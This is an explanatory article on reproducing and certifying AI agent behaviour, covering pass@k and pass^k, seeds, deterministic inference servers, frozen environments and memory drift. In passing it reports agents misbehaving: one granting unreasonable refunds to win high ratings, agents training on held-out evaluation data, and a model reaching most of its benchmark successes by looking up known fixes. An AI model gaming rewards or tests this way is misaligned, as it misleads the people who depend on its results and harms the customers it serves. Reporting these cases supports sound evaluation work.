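# Reproducing and certifying the behaviour of AI agents whose memory and context change

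## What one run of an agent does and does not show

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model specifies (such as looking up an order, editing a file or issuing a refund), and feeds back the results, repeating this cycle until the work ends or a limit is reached. Companies use agents in customer service, programming and office administration, and test them much as they test other software, by setting a task and seeing what happens. But an agent can pass a test one day and fail it the next even though nobody has changed its code. Two kinds of work address this problem, and they are easily confused. Reproducing a run means making past behaviour happen again step for step, usually to find a fault. Certifying an agent means stating, with evidence, how often it behaves acceptably and under what conditions.

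In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) followed a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of conversation with simulated users. The agent stored past cases with their ratings and drew on them for each new request. The researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60, although the model stayed the same throughout. Judging by the logs, the likely reason was that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. A tester who examined the agent at round 50 would have accurately reported that it was sound at that round, ten rounds before its safety collapsed.

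Refund handling can also go wrong in other ways. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a support case in which a stored summary misstated the 30-day refund window. In a scenario from *MemEvoBench* (2026), the agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for their parcels.

Memory probably caused the agent's failure in the simulation, but one history of 100 rounds can't settle it, and Shao and colleagues took most of their figures from a more controlled set-up with hand-written memories. Agents also fail tasks they have solved before when memory plays no part. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, reran an agent without memory and saw it fail 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most of its earlier attempts. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, compare this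 to the flaky tests of ordinary software, which pass and fail on the same code. They point out that a developer looking at a fresh failure may be unable to tell whether it came from a real defect, chance, the surroundings, or a mixture of these.

### The parts, and what the outcome depends on

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a step called sampling, software then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. The model computes the next set of probabilities from the text so far, including the token just picked, so a different pick early in a task can change everything that follows.

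The scaffold is the program around the model that builds the prompts, carries out tool calls and determines when to stop. Tools are the functions it can execute on the model's behalf, such as a database query or a payment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Context is everything the model reads at a given step: instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and retrieved documents. Memory is material the agent has stored from earlier sessions, whether word-for-word records, summaries or files it wrote for itself. In the agents covered here, memory takes effect when the scaffold or the agent fetches some of it into the context and the model reads it.

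A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from first prompt to final outcome. Its trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool responses. The outcome is separate from what the agent writes about it. In Anthropic's example, an agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

With these parts in hand, the result of a run can take the form of a function:

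Y = f(m, s, x, h, e, u)

Y is 1 if the run meets the test's criterion and 0 if it does not.

| Input | What it covers | A tester's usual hold on it |
|---|---|---|
| m, model version | the trained model and the service that runs it | good if the provider offers fixed versions, otherwise weak |
| s, scaffold | prompts, tool definitions, retry rules, step limits | full, where it is the tester's own code |
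| x, task | the request and the criterion for success | full in a test, little in service |
| h, memory state | what the agent has stored and can draw on now | full if the tester saves and restores it; many tests start with none |
| e, environment | databases, files, websites, other people and agents, computing resources | good in a sealed-off copy, poor with live services |
| u, random draws | token sampling, a simulated customer's wording, small variations in computation | partial |

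Model updates and computing resources can both affect an agent's results, and both are easy to overlook. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns that a provider's updates cause drift that repeating runs locally cannot remove, and advises testers either to fix the model version or to record that the provider offers no fixed one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between its set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

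Memory is the difficult input, for two reasons. First, what memory returns depends on the request, so the same memory state may be harmless for an address change and damaging for a refund. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's response as a draw from the model given the input and whatever memory returns for that input after a certain number of past interactions. Second, runs write to memory. Shao and colleagues describe the agent after each task as a function of the agent before the task, the trajectory and the feedback. Unless the tester blocks those writes or restores a saved copy (a snapshot) each time, each run changes the agent being tested.

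Hold the first five inputs fixed and let only the random draws vary, and Y becomes a coin with some bias. That bias is the pass rate:

p(m, s, x, h, e) = the probability, over u, that Y = 1

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define the same quantity for a fixed agent and grader. For a given task, this quantity is fixed but unknown, and only the outcome varies between attempts. It depends on the grading criterion as well as the agent. For example, in τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline service tasks, a program compares the final database with the one correct result and checks the agent's messages for required information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, acknowledge that an agent could pass this check even if it issued a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

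### Three claims a test result can serve

Someone who reports that an agent passed its refund test may be claiming any of three things:

- a run claim: this particular run took place, with this trajectory and this outcome;
- a rate claim: under these fixed conditions, the pass rate is at least some stated value, say 0.95;
- a deployment claim: the pass rate is at least 0.95 across the tasks, memory states and environments the agent will actually meet.

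A run claim needs a good record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a minimal one, which includes the task, the attempt, the versions in use, and the configuration of model, prompts, tools and memory. With a full trajectory as well, an investigator can replay the run, feeding the recorded model and tool responses back to the scaffold. If the same actions follow and lead to the same end state, the record hangs together. That is worth having when a customer disputes a refund or an engineer hunts for the step at which things went wrong. (A consistent record can still be a forged one, so an auditor will also want to know who kept it.)

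Replaying a run adds no evidence for a claim about a rate. Replay holds u at the values the draws took the first time, so a thousand replays evaluate the function at the same point and amount to one observation. Jarmak describes the general situation as "one run is one draw". Milletarì and Kundu make the underlying point about a statistical shortcut that counts the same run more than once, where they say that reusing an observed run is no substitute for a fresh independent outcome. Fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, has a similar effect to replay even when the model runs again.

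One run shows little about how often an agent succeeds. An agent that handles refunds correctly half the time will pass a single test half the time, so a pass shows only that the agent can succeed under those conditions. A failure shows only that it doesn't always succeed, but that is sometimes enough. If an agent must never pay out to an unverified account, one genuine failure proves that it doesn't meet the requirement, and a faithful replay of that failure is sufficient evidence.

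For anything in between, a rate claim requires live reruns, in which the model and tools are called again from the same snapshot with fresh random draws. In a comparison Jarmak describes, initially made without reruns, one configuration led the other by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300. One unlucky baseline score had produced the whole effect. After three runs per configuration, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero, and the difference on that task was exactly zero.

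More reruns will pin down a rate claim as tightly as the tester can afford. They won't turn it into a deployment claim. Milletarì and Kundu show why with a formula for the uncertainty of an average over M tasks, each run N times:

variance of the average = (τ² + q/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the true pass rates differ from task to task, and q/N is the noise from having only N runs of each. Raising N reduces only the q/N part of the error, whereas adding tasks reduces both parts. In their simulated example, 20 tasks with 20 runs each give an average of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.073. An analyst who treats the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gets a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct figure. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy on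 the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second.

The same reasoning applies to memory states and environments, but the formula assumes that the tested tasks are independent draws from the population of interest, which Milletarì and Kundu call a modelling assumption. An agent's memory states are not independent, because the agent builds each one from the last. A tester who wants a sample of them has to produce or collect such histories. A claim about success "across" conditions can also refer either to the average or to each condition separately. An agent that averages 0.95 over all conditions can still fail every time at one memory state in twenty. A buyer who cannot accept that needs a bound that holds at each state, which is much harder to show.

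### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures summarise repeated runs, and they answer different needs. For a single task with pass rate p:

- pass@1 = p, the chance that one run succeeds;
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds;
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k independent runs succeed.

The score for a set of tasks is the average of the per-task values. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") because pass@k, which programmers already used, suits work where an automatic check can select a good attempt and discard the rest. An agent that pays seven refunds wrongly and gets the eighth right counts as a success under pass@8, even though the money from the first seven is already gone.

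Suppose one agent passes every task 90% of the time, while another always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every task | 0.90 | 1.00 (rounded) | 0.43 |
| 90% always, 10% never | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An agent with a 90% chance of passing each task and an agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks will both pass about 90 tasks in a single run of 100, so their totals don't distinguish them. Rerunning just the ten or so failures does, because the first agent will now pass about nine in ten of them and the second will fail them all again. An operator who knows which tasks the second agent can't do may be able to send those to a person, whereas the first agent's failures can affect any customer.

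These two agents are the extremes. For a given pass@1, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same pass rate and highest when each task either always passes or always fails, so an agent with a pass@1 of 0.90 can have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90. Raising pass@1 to the kth power therefore gives the lowest possible pass^k and usually understates the actual score.

Real agents fall between these two cases. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business-workflow tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once (pass@20), the highest share of any model in the comparison, but it solved 17.60% in all 20 runs (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1, at 58.31%, but second on pass^20, at 46.89%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so most of its successes must come from tasks that it solves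 nearly every time.

These pass^20 figures are slightly high because they were calculated by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, a method that Milletarì and Kundu prove overestimates on average. For c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs contributes 0.36 under the first method and 0 under the unbiased one. However, the unbiased estimate can change sharply with one result when there are few runs. With ten runs, the pass^8 estimate is 1.00 for ten successes and 0.20 for nine.

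These calculations assume that the k runs are independent and start from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* says its formulas are valid when earlier attempts leave outside state unchanged for later ones. On a test bench, restoring the snapshot before each run meets this condition. An agent in service that learns from its cases breaks it by design, so a pass^8 of 0.90 measured from a restored snapshot is not the chance that the agent will treat the next eight customers correctly. By the eighth customer, the agent has seven more cases in memory, and in the simulation that Shao and colleagues ran, one generous refund seems to have been enough to change the agent's later behaviour.

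## Fixing the model's randomness with seeds and deterministic inference

Random draws are one of the six inputs that decide whether an agent passes. Most come from a program's random number generator, and a tester can often fix these by setting the generator's starting point, or seed. But an agent given the same task, files and settings often takes a different path on the next run, even with sampling switched off, partly because of the way servers do arithmetic.

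### How software draws a token

The probabilities from which software samples a token start out as scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Software divides every logit z by a number called the temperature, T, and converts the results:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 0.87, and raising it to 2 lowers the probability to 0.51. The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0, so at that setting software always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

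At any higher temperature, the software uses a random number to choose the token. It can lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw a number in that range, and take the token whose segment contains it. In the example at temperature 1, a draw of 0.50 gives the first token and a draw of 0.80 gives the second. A seed fixes the sequence of draws but not the probabilities, so the same seed can give a different token if the probabilities change slightly. For example, a draw of 0.66 picks the first token when its probability is 0.665, but the second when the first token's probability is 0.655.

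A server that handles many requests at once also has to keep each request's random numbers separate. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, does this. The usual sampling function gave different results depending on which requests the server processed together. Its replacement computes a noise value for each token from the request's own seed, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token has the same chance of being picked as in ordinary sampling, and the same seed always gives the same token if the logits are also identical, which this method does not itself ensure.

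### Why temperature 0 still gives different text

Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to push the total up to the next number BF16 can hold, about 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer.

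A model's logits come from very long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into pieces and adds in parallel. The operation that would let the pieces' arrival order affect the result is usually absent when a model computes its logits. This is the main observation of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Willison (2025) quotes it in a note of the same title. The post rejects the common explanation that results vary because the pieces arrive in an unpredictable order, depending on which part of the chip finishes first. Running the same calculation twice on the same batch of requests gives exactly the same results.

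To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in batches whose size varies with demand. Its kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, split their sums differently depending on the batch size, so other customers' traffic can alter the rounding when the server processes a tester's request.

He and colleagues measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. According to Nowrin's seminar slides on the work, this produced 80 distinct completions, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, according to the newsletter The Signal, 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which divide each sum in the same way whatever else is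 in the batch, and all 1,000 completions were identical. Matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower with these kernels, and LMSYS puts the slowdown of the whole system at 61.5%.

Like batch size, the type and number of GPUs can affect rounding. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one small reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. (The paper's abstract calls this "up to 9% variation", which could be mistaken for the full range.) On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16, although its answers to more than 90% of the problems diverged at some point. Repeating one particular run is therefore much harder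 than getting a stable average.

The wording changes easily because the model's two most likely next words are often nearly tied. In one of the paper's examples, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose different words. Computing in FP32 reduces the share of MATH500 problems with any divergence to 2.2%, but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of problems diverge.

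They also argue that low precision adds noise when testers sample at a normal temperature and average over several runs, but their evidence for this is weaker. For the same reasoning model on AIME'24, 16-run averages varied across set-ups with a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, BF16 varied less than FP32, at 0.4 points against 0.7. Sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points in an average of 16 runs on 30 problems. Precision matters a great deal for repeating a greedy run, but these figures give little reason to worry about it when estimating a pass rate from many sampled runs.

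### Deterministic servers and their limits

Two widely used open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a deterministic mode. In vLLM, a single setting turns it on, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The feature is still in beta and needs a fairly recent NVIDIA GPU, and the page lists the models it has been tested on. The page's example uses a seed at temperature 0.7, so the mode isn't limited to greedy decoding. SGLang's mode also accepts a seed for each request. In 50 trials of SGLang's hardest test, the ordinary mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs and the deterministic mode produced one. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

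Making one request deterministic can slow down the server for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch in which only one request needs deterministic output, but all the requests have to go through the slower kernels, and the server's throughput falls by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work so that each stage always has the same shape. Most of the ordinary, faster kernels then split their sums in the same way each time.

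Agents also make it harder for these modes to keep output reproducible. At each step, the model uses the whole conversation so far, including text it wrote earlier. The server may have kept its intermediate results for that text, or it may have discarded them to free memory. If it discarded them, it recomputes them by processing the text as a single block, although the model first produced it one token at a time. This can change the rounding, so an agent's next action can depend on how full the server's memory was.

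In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard that covers these cases. Under a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state must produce bit-identical logits, however the server schedules the work. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang with two small models and two versions of the attention kernel. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM matched in every comparison. SGLang did too with one kernel, but with the other it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text generated token by token and the same text processed as a block. On Gemma3-4B, both servers showed mismatches in every category of test with either kernel. Many of these logit differences would leave the chosen token unchanged, but a tester who relies on a deterministic mode should still check it with the actual model and with long, multi-step conversations.

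Qin and colleagues also built a server, Vosti, and formally proved that it is deterministic under stated assumptions about the compiler and hardware. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than the ordinary modes. The guarantee no longer holds if the hardware, compiler or number format changes. Batch-invariant kernels have the same limit, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out, so a run saved on one type of GPU may not repeat on another. Determinism also does not imply correctness. Qin and colleagues note that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

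### How far agent runs drift apart

A changed word can do more harm in an agent's output than in an essay about Feynman, because the agent acts on its words and each action determines what it reads next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect of this randomness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automated tests check the agent's repair. They ran three open models with each of two scaffolds (their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym), both at the developers' recommended temperature and at 0. Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories.

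The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved per run and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
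| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, and in four of them the spread was larger. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. A tester who chose it to make results more repeatable would not have succeeded, and would have measured a much weaker agent than the one users run at the recommended setting.

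A score over 500 tasks also hides most of the variation, because lucky and unlucky results on different tasks cancel out. Results on single tasks varied far more. With R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving a task in one run (pass@1), a 52.9% chance of solving it at least once in five runs (pass@5) and a 15.5% chance of solving it in all five (pass^5), averaged over tasks. The gap between the last two figures means that five runs had about a 37% chance of including both a success and a failure. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, that chance was lower but still 27%, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in any setup was 24.9 points.

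Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it moved from token 9 to token 32. Greedy decoding delayed the first difference by a few dozen tokens in trajectories thousands of tokens long.

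In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, loops over numbered pages of results. The runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, but at token 94 one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more widely and solved the task. The split came before either run had called a tool, so the test environment can't have caused it. It is less certain that those few words decided the outcome, since both runs had many later chances to succeed or fail.

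Many deployed agents shorten or summarise earlier material when a conversation grows long, but both scaffolds only add each new message to the end. Because a model generates the summary, the summary can differ between runs, and every later step then relies on it instead of the original record. Summarising could also discard differences that no longer matter. Bjarnason and colleagues leave summaries to future work, so their results cannot show which effect is stronger.

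Pass or fail is a coarse measure, and ten runs on each of 500 tasks reveal little about the full range of results on any one task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) instead reports 584 runs on a single task. The agent received a working program that predicts late flights and had to improve it. The researchers scored each resulting program on a million unseen flights, using the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

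The main experiment paired three agents with two open-weight models and ran each pairing 52 times under fixed settings. The six averages lay within 0.0095 of each other, while repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When two agents on the same model were compared by their averages over three runs, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Even a larger model with a clear average advantage lost to the smaller one 28% of the time when each ran once. These results come from one task, and their sizes depend on the data. On flights from the following year, the differences between pairings and the variation within them both shrank, but the variation within them was still larger.

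Rare behaviour was even harder to catch. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on labelled flights reserved for evaluation, and those ten runs included the seven highest scores. One pairing broke the rules in 5 of its 52 runs, so a tester who ran it once would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no violation.

### Choosing a set-up

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used hosted services, where another company runs the model. They fixed the agent versions and model names, but a hosted model's software, load and request routing can still change without notice. Their figures therefore include variation from both sampling and any changes at the service. This is not a problem for estimating how the agent behaves in use, because customers will meet the same variation, but it is a serious obstacle to repeating a single run.

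| Set-up | What the tester can fix | What can still vary | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | the settings and model versions it offers | batches, hardware, server software | live reruns to estimate a pass rate |
| Own server, ordinary mode | model files, software, GPU type, other traffic | batch size and reuse of earlier results, unless the tester controls both | large numbers of live reruns |
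| Own server, deterministic mode | the same, plus rounding under changing load | results on other hardware, and any cases the mode doesn't cover | repeating and examining single runs |

Before relying on a hosted service, a tester needs to know whether it accepts a seed and what it promises when given one, whether the chosen model allows a change of temperature, and whether the model name refers to one fixed version or to the newest one. The tester can then run an experiment like He's by choosing a prompt that calls for a long answer, sending it a hundred times at temperature 0, at different hours, and counting the distinct replies. More than one distinct reply shows that exact repetition is not available. Identical replies are encouraging but don't prove that a long agent run will repeat.

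Testers who run the model on their own server should be able to remove most of the variation without special kernels by sending requests one at a time and switching off the reuse of earlier results. This relies on He and colleagues' finding that the same batch gives the same result. The method is slow, but that may not matter when tracing a single failure.

### Why one seed is one observation

A fixed seed on a deterministic server is a good debugging tool. If an agent issues a wrong refund at step 30, an engineer can add logging, run it again and reach the same mistake. The engineer can also correct a tool and confirm that this particular failure has gone. The method works as long as the context is the same up to the point of interest. (Where the server isn't deterministic, serving recorded model outputs does much the same job.)

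Reruns with that seed count as only one observation of the agent's pass rate, just as replays do. Suppose an agent handles a refund task correctly 70% of the time. A tester restores the snapshot before each run, uses a deterministic server and sets the seed to 42. Every run then follows the same trajectory, so the measured pass rate will be either 100% or 0%, however many runs the tester does. If the runs were independent, a hundred passes in a row would be strong evidence of a pass rate above 70%, because a 70% agent would manage that with a probability of about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Here the probability was 70%, because the other 99 runs repeat the first.

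The frozen test is also unreliable at detecting regressions. Suppose a developer rewords an instruction without changing the 70% pass rate. The new prompt changes the probabilities from the first token, so the same seed in effect produces a fresh trajectory. The chance that the result flips, from pass to fail or the reverse, is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The developer could easily spend a day looking for a fault that the rewording did not introduce. Choosing the seed after seeing results is worse, because an agent that succeeds only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing with at least one of five seeds.

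Testers can keep the debugging benefit and still measure a rate by giving each run its own seed from a list fixed in advance. Fifty seeds give fifty samples, and testers can rerun any failure exactly. If a team keeps adjusting its agent until all fifty runs pass, it will need new seeds for an unbiased estimate.

If an operator also runs the agent deterministically in service, with the same seed or at temperature 0, the frozen test accurately shows how the agent will behave there, but only for exactly the same request in exactly the same state. A customer's message, an order number or today's date is enough to change the context, and an agent with memory brings different records to each case, so one frozen run is little evidence of how the agent will behave in other cases.

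### Reusing seeds to compare two versions

Seeds have another possible use, when the question is whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. Running both with the same seeds might let good and bad luck cancel. Simulation engineers use this method under the name of common random numbers. If Y_A and Y_B are the results of the two versions with the same seed, then

variance of (Y_A − Y_B) = variance of Y_A + variance of Y_B − 2 × covariance of Y_A and Y_B

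If two versions of an agent each pass 70% of the time, the difference between their results on a pair of runs has a variance of 0.42 when the results are independent and 0.42 × (1 − ρ) when they have a correlation of ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, a tester would need a fifth as many pairs of runs to estimate that difference with the same precision.

The method depends on each random number having the same role in both runs. In a queueing simulation, the tenth number might set the tenth customer's arrival time under either version. A language model uses the tenth number to select the tenth token, and once the two texts differ, it is selecting from unrelated continuations. Bjarnason and colleagues didn't test shared seeds, but their results at temperature 0 suggest how soon the texts would differ. Sampling adds no randomness at that temperature, yet two runs of the same version still usually diverged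 within the first few dozen tokens. A new version with a different prompt has different probabilities from the start. Most of the correlation due to the seed, and most of the saving, is likely to disappear over the thousands of tokens that follow.

A change that takes effect late is the exception. Suppose a developer rewrites the code behind the address-change tool but leaves its description alone. On a deterministic server with shared seeds, both versions of the agent behave identically until they first call that tool and get different responses. Runs that never call it are identical, so they add no noise to the comparison, and the tester can concentrate on the rest. With a new system prompt or a new model, the runs have no such shared beginning.

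Giving both versions the same tasks is a more dependable form of pairing. A task that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, so this shared difficulty cancels out when their results are compared, however early the texts diverge. Random variation between runs remains, and reducing it still requires more runs or more tasks.

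## Freezing the environment and the incoming context

A comparison of two versions of an agent is fair only if both get the same tasks and every run starts from the same files, records, permissions and date. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026), for example, imitates the software of a construction company's finance department with 35 mock applications, including accounting, email and banking. Each application can build its starting data from fixed inputs, save and restore its full state, and list what an agent has changed. An automatic check rebuilds the data from the same inputs and requires the copies to match byte for byte.

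Even when every attempt started from the same state and ran at temperature 0, the strongest of three models had a pass@1 of 0.67 and a pass^5 of only 0.38 across 40 tasks. Srivastava therefore attributes the gap to the servers running the model. Freezing the environment rules out many explanations when two runs differ, but it doesn't make an agent behave the same way each time.

### Capturing the starting state

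Most testers begin with a container, which packages a program with the files and libraries it needs but shares the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system and uses more resources. *UI-CUBE* (2025) uses containers because they start in under 20 seconds and about 15 fit on a 16 GB server. The tester should identify the container's image by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, as *Relic* (2026) requires. A name such as "latest" may later refer to a different image.

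A fixed image doesn't control what the agent downloads while it works. According to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), all 89 tasks in version 2.0 had fixed images, yet nine broke because an outside dependency had changed. Storing the exact package versions inside the image prevents this and takes only extra disk space. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) instead filters the package index by date, using a program that shows only the Python packages available on a chosen day. This method still relies on an outside service, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes repairing graders that hit download limits at such services.

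Some file systems can take a snapshot almost instantly because they store only what changes afterwards. Running programs are harder to capture, since the tester has to save their working memory too. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved both files and memory repeatedly during agents' tasks. Full copies added 20% to the running time of system-administration tasks and 59% to that of software-configuration tasks, while saving only the changes added 1% and just under 3%. A restored program may not be exactly as it was. The method in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) closes the program's network connections, and the checks afterwards can't prove that everything else is identical. A tester who only needs a common starting point can avoid this problem by stopping all programs before the snapshot and starting them afresh each time.

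None of these snapshots includes a database on another company's server. If an agent updates remote records and writes a local report about them, restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the updated records in place. Guo and colleagues' system logs how to undo each database change and blocks any change it can't undo, which added 3% to running time. They assume that nobody else is editing the same data. Using a private copy of the database is simpler, if the owner allows it.

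Sent emails can't be reliably recalled, so many tests replace mail and similar services with substitutes that log each request, as *AgentS4D* (2026) does. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real calendar, email and notes applications. It builds each starting state twice and compares the snapshots. Each task costs $35 to $40 and takes one to two hours to build and check, and the runs must go one at a time to avoid interfering with each other.

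Liang and colleagues prefer real applications partly because a test that stores an inbox as a text file never produces a permission error. Permissions are easy to record as a list of what each test account can read, change and spend, although someone has to maintain the accounts. If the tester leaves the permissions out, an agent with administrator rights may pass by opening a record it couldn't open once deployed.

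The clock matters wherever a rule or a software test depends on the date. If a New York shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery, a customer whose order arrived on 1 October can still ask for one at 9.30 p.m. on 31 October. But a container set to Universal Time dates the request 1 November, so the agent refuses it. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) describes a test that expects the output "4 months ago", which is correct only with the clock set back to 2020. Srivastava gives every application its date as an input, which works if the tester can change the code. Other tools intercept a program's request for the time. *Themis* (2026) points out that these tools don't change the times the kernel writes on files, so a file the agent has just created may be dated months later than the time the agent sees.

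Network access is easy to block, but the tester then has to supply everything the agent would have fetched. Leaving it open can change what a test measures. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined coding tests based on old bugs whose fixes are public. Restricting internet access and removing the project's later history lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on one set of tests from 87.1% to 73.0%. An automated review of the original runs had found that 63% of the model's successes came from looking up the known fix.

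### How memory limits moved a benchmark score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from changing only the containers' resource limits. At the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended memory, and the infrastructure error rate was 5.8%. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut this to 2.1%, and removing the limits cut it to 0.5%.

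The success rate barely changed between the first two settings, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. With no limits, it rose by almost 4 more points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources must have helped agents solve tasks. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. The memory limit partly determines which approach succeeds, so it is part of the test. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, raising the limit fivefold improved scores by 1.54 points.

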